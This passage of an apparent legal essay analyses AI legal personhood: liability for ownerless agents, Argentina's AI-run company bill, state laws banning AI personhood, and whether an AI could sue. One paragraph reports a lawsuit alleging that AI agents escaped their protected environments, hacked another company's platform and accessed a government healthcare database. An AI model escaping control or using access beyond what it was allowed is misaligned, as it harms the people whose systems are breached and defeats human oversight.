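The shield objection assumes that someone is behind the AI. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* discusses an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. In other cases, an owner might hide behind anonymous companies. The paper considers requiring every AI to have a responsible human or company, but notes that this fails when nobody can find the sponsor. It proposes sanctioning the AI itself, so that a court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software. For AIs with known owners, it suggests a "digital peculium", registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they cause.

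The gap is real, but personhood isn't obviously needed to close it. If the agent has money in an account, a court could in principle seize the money much as it arrests a ship, without treating the software as a person. If the agent has no money, making it a legal person wouldn't provide any to pay a claimant. Another concern in the paper is that known owners will escape liability by saying they couldn't foresee what their AI would do, but a legislature could make them liable regardless.

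Making ownerless agents liable in place of their former owners would also give a developer who feared a lawsuit a reason to abandon its AI, as the founder in Bayern's scenario does by withdrawing. A law on ownerless agents would therefore need to keep the people who released them liable, or require enough capital or insurance before release.

### Argentina's non-human corporations

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a new kind of company that would make some of these arrangements possible. Futurism quotes him describing "non-human corporations" as "entities operated by AI agents or robots", in which humans may hold shares but don't have to. In May 2026 his government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 general companies law.

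The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that companies without an accountable human would leave a gap in liability. Milei answered in June in the Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), an official statement. He argues that legal personhood lets an organisation have a net worth, and that if an AI cheated him, he would rather have a net worth to claim against than no protection. AI-run companies would face the same penalties as other companies. Harari holds that an AI would be reckless because it can't go to prison, but also that it would do everything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its death. Milei sees a tension between these claims and finds it likely that AI firms would be more cautious than humans.

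Milei is right that claimants need assets, but personhood doesn't guarantee that a company has enough, and a firm with little capital has little to lose from a huge judgment. Claimants may also have some protection without personhood. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, Milei cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case about a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which runs on rules recorded in software on a blockchain. A federal court in California found that the organisation could count as a general partnership, a form without limited liability. Milei takes the case as evidence that existing law doesn't suit autonomous entities. But a claimant with a $5 million loss would do better suing partners who are personally liable than a company with $1 million in assets.

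The bill was less radical than Milei's description. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reported in July that even the most autonomous format, modelled on a DAO, needed a human legal representative for some acts and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The promoter's liability would help early creditors, but perhaps not someone the AI injured years later.

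In August the government retreated further. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, had announced that automated companies would need a responsible natural or legal person. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also reported that the government had decided to amend the provisions. Senators were still discussing the wording. If a company can fill the role, a claimant might find that the responsible person behind an AI-run company is another company with just as little money.

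### Whom claimants sue now

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 concerns alleged autonomous conduct by AIs but names no AI as a defendant. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, four organisations allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform. They also describe other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and emphasise that the AIs acted without human control. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and six companies from the Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX groups.

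This choice makes sense because the plaintiffs want an injunction, which is useful only against someone who can comply with it. They also accuse the companies of developing systems that the companies neither understand nor control, so the agents' autonomy is part of the case against the companies. A complaint can't establish that the companies are liable, or that a court would refuse to hear a case against an AI, but this one does show that lawyers can build a case about autonomous conduct without an AI defendant.

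Virginia's law gives delivery robots a pedestrian's "rights and responsibilities", but those words don't explicitly allow anyone to sue a robot. Suppose a robot runs into a woman and breaks her wrist. A careless pedestrian would have to compensate her, but the robot has no money. If the quoted words are only shorthand for the pedestrian rules, as Kurki suggests, she would have to seek compensation from the business that operates the robot.

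## Could an AI sue, and who would act for it?

The delivery robot would do no better as a plaintiff, since the claim for any damage to it would belong to its owner. To sue in its own right, it would have to be something that people can wrong. Kurki's account of claim-rights in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* leads to this argument:

1. To sue in its own right, an entity needs a claim-right against the defendant.
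2. Normally, only something with ultimate value can hold claim-rights.
3. So an AI can normally sue in its own right only if it has ultimate value.

A legislature could let an AI sue to enforce the public's rights, as some American environmental statutes let citizens sue polluters, but such a suit wouldn't remedy a wrong to the AI.

The second premise has exceptions. If Mary hires a group of friends, Kurki thinks she owes the payment to the group and not to any one of them, since the friends may not yet have decided whether to share the money, invest it or give it away. The group has no ultimate value apart from its members, but it can hold a claim-right because it is their shared project. Kurki extends this idea to AIs, so an AI might hold claim-rights either because it matters for its own sake or because it runs a project that humans have set up.

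### An AI that matters for its own sake

An AI with ultimate value could be a purely passive legal person, like an infant, but claim-rights alone wouldn't enable it to sue. Under Kurki's imagined Robot Welfare Act, a household robot would be in the same legal position as a cow under an animal-welfare statute. If its owner burned it for fun, the state could prosecute him, but nobody could sue in the robot's name unless the legislature also added the remedy incidents and said who may use them.

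It is also unclear how anyone would establish that an AI has ultimate value. Kurki doesn't try to settle the question, which is partly about ethics and partly about what AIs are like. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some inner experience within a decade. It adds that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. A judge could hardly settle whether an AI has ultimate value on the evidence in one lawsuit.

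### An AI that runs a project

Kurki's second route starts with the example of a foundation set up to preserve an old manuscript. Even if its board members don't care about the manuscript, each has an interest, as an administrator, in doing the work without obstruction. That interest passes to whoever takes over the job.

If a single AI did all the board's work, it could hold claim-rights without having any interests of its own. Someone once thought the manuscript worth preserving, and that human purpose supports claim-rights for whoever or whatever runs the foundation. If the foundation's rules required a newer AI every five years, each AI would hold those claim-rights only while it ran the foundation.

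In Kurki's commercial example, a property tycoon owns land in the Blackacre District, where nobody will deal with him. He puts money into a company, AI Inc., whose purpose is to promote business in the district, and uses Bayern's method to leave an AI in sole control. Elisabeth then owes AI Inc. $5,000 under a contract. The tycoon gains if the district prospers, but so does every other landowner there. If Elisabeth doesn't pay, this directly hinders only AI Inc.'s goals, so Kurki concludes that AI Inc. holds the claim-right.

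A lawsuit over the debt would look ordinary. AI Inc. would be the plaintiff, the AI would decide whether to sue, and any money recovered would go into the company's account. In an American federal court, the company would also need a lawyer, as all companies do.

The five-year rule makes the AI look like the temporary occupant of an office, so the AI itself may not hold any rights here. Kurki partly agrees, saying that people owe these duties to the AI as the representative of a legal platform and not as a "private individual". American law already has plaintiffs of this kind, since a trustee can sue in her own name for someone else's benefit. But Liebman (2026) notes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the law typically reserves roles such as trustee and company director for legal persons.

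An AI company that no longer serves any human project is a harder case for Kurki. Suppose a programming error makes AI Inc. spend its money in ways that harm the tycoon and everyone else. The reason for giving it claim-rights has then gone, but Kurki still thinks it holds them for as long as the legal system recognises its contracts. When a religious idol supposedly owns property, one can say that the rights really belong to its human administrator, but AI Inc. has no shareholders or board who could hold the rights instead. Its contracts would also make little sense if Elisabeth owed her $5,000 to nobody. Kurki adds that a legal system that recognised AI Inc.'s contracts in this situation would probably be making a moral mistake.

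This concession weakens his second premise. AI Inc. holds claim-rights only because the law treats it as a creditor, even though it has neither ultimate value nor a human project behind it. He may not need to concede so much, because someone else could hold the rights. Common-law systems have long passed ownerless property to the state, and a legislature could have courts appoint a receiver to collect the debt and close down the company.

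### Can a legislature make anything a legal person?

If legal recognition is enough to make a company that has gone wrong a legal person, it may seem enough to make anything one. Kurki calls this the Anything-Goes View. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales apply it to AI in a 2021 paper, arguing that an AI becomes a legal person once a head of state, legislature or court decides that it is one, whatever the AI is like. If they are right, an AI doesn't need ultimate value or a human project to be a legal person.

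Kurki replies with the example of a sip of coffee he took at 5.35pm on 26 June 2022. A legislature could declare the sip a legal person, but it is hard to see what the declaration would mean. If that is right, there are some limits on what can be a legal person, and the dispute is about where they lie. Kurki thinks a legal person must at least be able to have interests and suffer harm, and an active legal person must also be capable of rational action.

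Siltala defends the broader view with the example of a sacred rock, which could have a legal spokesman just as an idol has a priest. Kurki answers that this makes sense to people who believe the rock has a will. A lawyer may have to imagine that the rock has one to work out what the priests must do. But someone analysing the law from outside can accept that the law is valid and still deny that the rock is a legal person.

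The dispute would matter little to a judge, who would have to hear the case on either view if a statute allowed an AI to sue for damages. It would matter more to the AI's guardian, who has to decide whether a settlement is good for the AI. If the AI has no interests, the guardian has no basis for deciding. The statute could define what counts as the AI's interest, such as staying in operation. But the guardian would then be pursuing a purpose that humans had chosen, which is much closer to Kurki's second route than to a claim by an AI that matters for its own sake.

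### The whales and the monkey

The nearest American precedents involve animals. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued in the name of the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins over the US Navy's use of low-frequency sonar. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Constitution doesn't stop Congress from authorising suits in the name of animals, any more than it stops suits in the name of companies, ships or infants. But the environmental statutes in the case didn't authorise animals to sue, and the court thought Congress would have said so plainly if it had wanted such an extraordinary result.

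*Naruto v. Slater* (2018) concerned Naruto, a macaque in Indonesia that took pictures of itself with photographer David Slater's unattended camera. When Slater published the pictures, the animal-rights group PETA sued him for infringing the monkey's copyright. PETA claimed to be Naruto's next friend, someone who sues for a person who can't do so alone. A next friend must have a significant relationship with the plaintiff, and the Ninth Circuit found that PETA hadn't shown a closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal. It also held that nobody could be an animal's next friend unless Congress authorised it.

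The court nevertheless followed *Cetacean* and accepted that Naruto had constitutional standing, since the complaint alleged economic harm to him. He lost because the Copyright Act doesn't authorise animals to sue. By then PETA had settled with Slater and asked the court to dismiss the appeal. The court refused, and suggested that PETA was protecting its own interests at Naruto's expense.

These cases suggest that Congress could let AIs sue, but that courts won't read permission into a statute that doesn't mention them. An AI would also need an injury. Naruto relied on lost copyright income, but an AI would struggle to do the same because, as Liebman reports, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held in 2025 that an AI isn't an "author" and can't own the copyright in its works.

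### Whose claim is it?

Whether a claim belongs to an AI depends on whether the AI is the representative or the one being represented. The AI that runs the manuscript foundation represents the foundation, so if a thief took the manuscript, the claim would be the foundation's. A robot with a guardian would be in the same position as the infant Mari, and the claim would be the robot's own.

A legislature could also set up a robot protection office with the power to sue people who mistreat robots. The claims would then belong to the office rather than the robot. Kurki makes a similar distinction for nature. A law can give a mountain legal personhood directly, or indirectly by creating a legal person, such as a "Mountain X Management Entity", to look after it. He thinks the two approaches might work in much the same way, though their symbolic effects may differ.

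The best-known direct law is New Zealand's 2017 act on the Whanganui River. Kurki doubts that the river itself is a legal person, and Alexander and colleagues deny it. They say the legal person is an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river, since a legislature can abolish the legal person but not the river. They call the organisation a fictional person, which the law creates, and a human being a natural person, whom the law only recognises. They call the recognition of natural persons "legal identity", a term the United Nations uses for what people normally get when their birth is registered.

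This distinction affects what it would mean to sue "on behalf of" an AI. If the AI had only fictional personhood, the plaintiff would be an organisation, much like a company, whose claim could survive even if someone deleted the AI. An AI with legal identity would hold the claim itself, so deleting it might be more like killing the plaintiff, and a representative would have to put the AI's interests first.

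### Choosing a representative

A parent usually represents a child in court. The nearest equivalent for an AI is the company that built or owns it, but that company is also the most likely defendant in a case about the AI's mistreatment. When a parent and child are on opposite sides, a court can appoint a guardian ad litem, an independent person who protects the child's interests in that case. The federal rules provide for this when a "minor or incompetent person" has no representative, but those words don't obviously cover an AI.

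A legislature could instead name the representative in the statute. In New Zealand, two people act for the Whanganui River, one nominated by the government and the other by the Māori tribes with interests in it. An AI might similarly have a public guardian with no ties to its developer. A campaign group would be a riskier choice, given how PETA handled Naruto's case.

Even a good guardian would face an opponent who controlled her client. Suppose she accuses a manufacturer of tormenting its robots during tests, and the next software update makes every robot say it enjoyed the tests. She couldn't simply rely on what the robots had said before the update, because the manufacturer had trained them then too. A court would probably have to order the manufacturer to preserve the robots' earlier software and records before deciding the case.

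If a robot's owner received title to whatever the robot acquired, as with the Roman *peculium*, the manufacturer, as owner, would get back any damages it paid. The robots would also need property that their owner couldn't claim, or someone independent to hold the money for them.

### Which AI is the plaintiff?

A developer can store a model, copy it and run thousands of instances at once. Alexander and colleagues would consider treating only "suitably individuated" AIs as persons, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled which systems or instances would qualify.

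Suppose a user torments one running instance of a model for a week, and the developer then copies that instance, memories included. If the instance was the victim, two claimants now remember the same injury, and a court would have to decide whether a settlement with one binds the other. If the model was the victim, the claim also covers thousands of instances that the user never tormented.

Kurki's second route largely avoids the problem of identifying the AI. Elisabeth owes AI Inc. $5,000 no matter how many copies of the AI run the company or which model has replaced them. But an AI that sues on the ground that it matters for its own sake seeks a remedy for harm to itself, so the court has to know which AI was harmed.

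### Statutes that deny AI personhood

Several American states have acted to rule out AI personhood in advance. On 1 September 2026, AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counted bills in 12 states since 2022 and four laws, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Liebman treats North Dakota's law differently, because the legislature removed the ban from the bill and passed only a general definition of "person". Two weeks later, James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* on another proposal, which would also prevent AI from serving as a shield from criminal liability.

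Tennessee's law is the newest of the four. According to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), the bill passed the state House 93 to 2 and excludes AI from three legal definitions. Because the four laws are worded differently, they seem to remove different sets of Kurki's incidents.

| State | Wording | Incidents it seems to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Unclear, because the law doesn't define personhood, but probably the ability to be a plaintiff |
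| North Dakota (2023) | Defines "person" for the state's code | At most, those that a statute gives to a "person" |
| Utah (2024) | No governmental entity may grant or recognise an AI's legal personhood, meaning the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person | All of them, or only the full set |
| Tennessee (2026) | AI is not a "human being", "life" or a "natural person" | Those reserved for humans, but perhaps not those that companies have |

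Idaho's ban on AI personhood appears in a chapter of the state code called "Parties to Actions", so a judge there would probably refuse to let an AI sue. How much further the ban goes depends on the theory of personhood. Under the Rights-or-Duties version of the Orthodox View, a single right would make an AI a person, so the ban rules out every right. Under the Bundle Theory, standing is only one incident of personhood, so a later law could let a guardian sue for a robot without making the robot a person.

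Utah's definition is similarly ambiguous. "The legal rights and obligations of an individual" could mean any one of them or all of them. The first reading seems too broad, because the law also covers nonhuman animals, and Utah still punishes cruelty to them. On the interest theory, this protection gives animals a right that humans also have. The law binds courts, agencies and the legislature, although a later legislature could repeal it. Liebman notes that the Nonhuman Rights Project challenged the law in January 2025 and that a trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

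AI Frontiers describes newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that list the incidents they would deny AIs, such as owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. Missouri's bill also declares AIs "non-sentient entities". A legislature can withhold remedies from any entity, as the law of slavery showed, but if Kurki is right about the limits of legislation, a legislature can't settle whether an AI has interests by declaring that it does or doesn't.

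Many supporters of these bills worry about AI defendants. Oklahoma's bill passed the state's House by 94 votes to 2, and The Regulatory Review quotes its sponsor as wanting to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". That is a reason to keep companies liable, but not to stop AIs from suing. On the Bundle Theory, a legislature could keep companies liable and still let AIs sue.

For now the laws change little, since AIs have no legal rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own. The Ninth Circuit's treatment of animals suggests judges were unlikely to do that anyway. The enacted laws don't address companies that AIs run, and Idaho's law expressly preserves the legal personhood of the kinds of business entity the state already recognised. If Bayern's method works in Idaho, AI Inc. could probably still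 sue Elisabeth for her $5,000.
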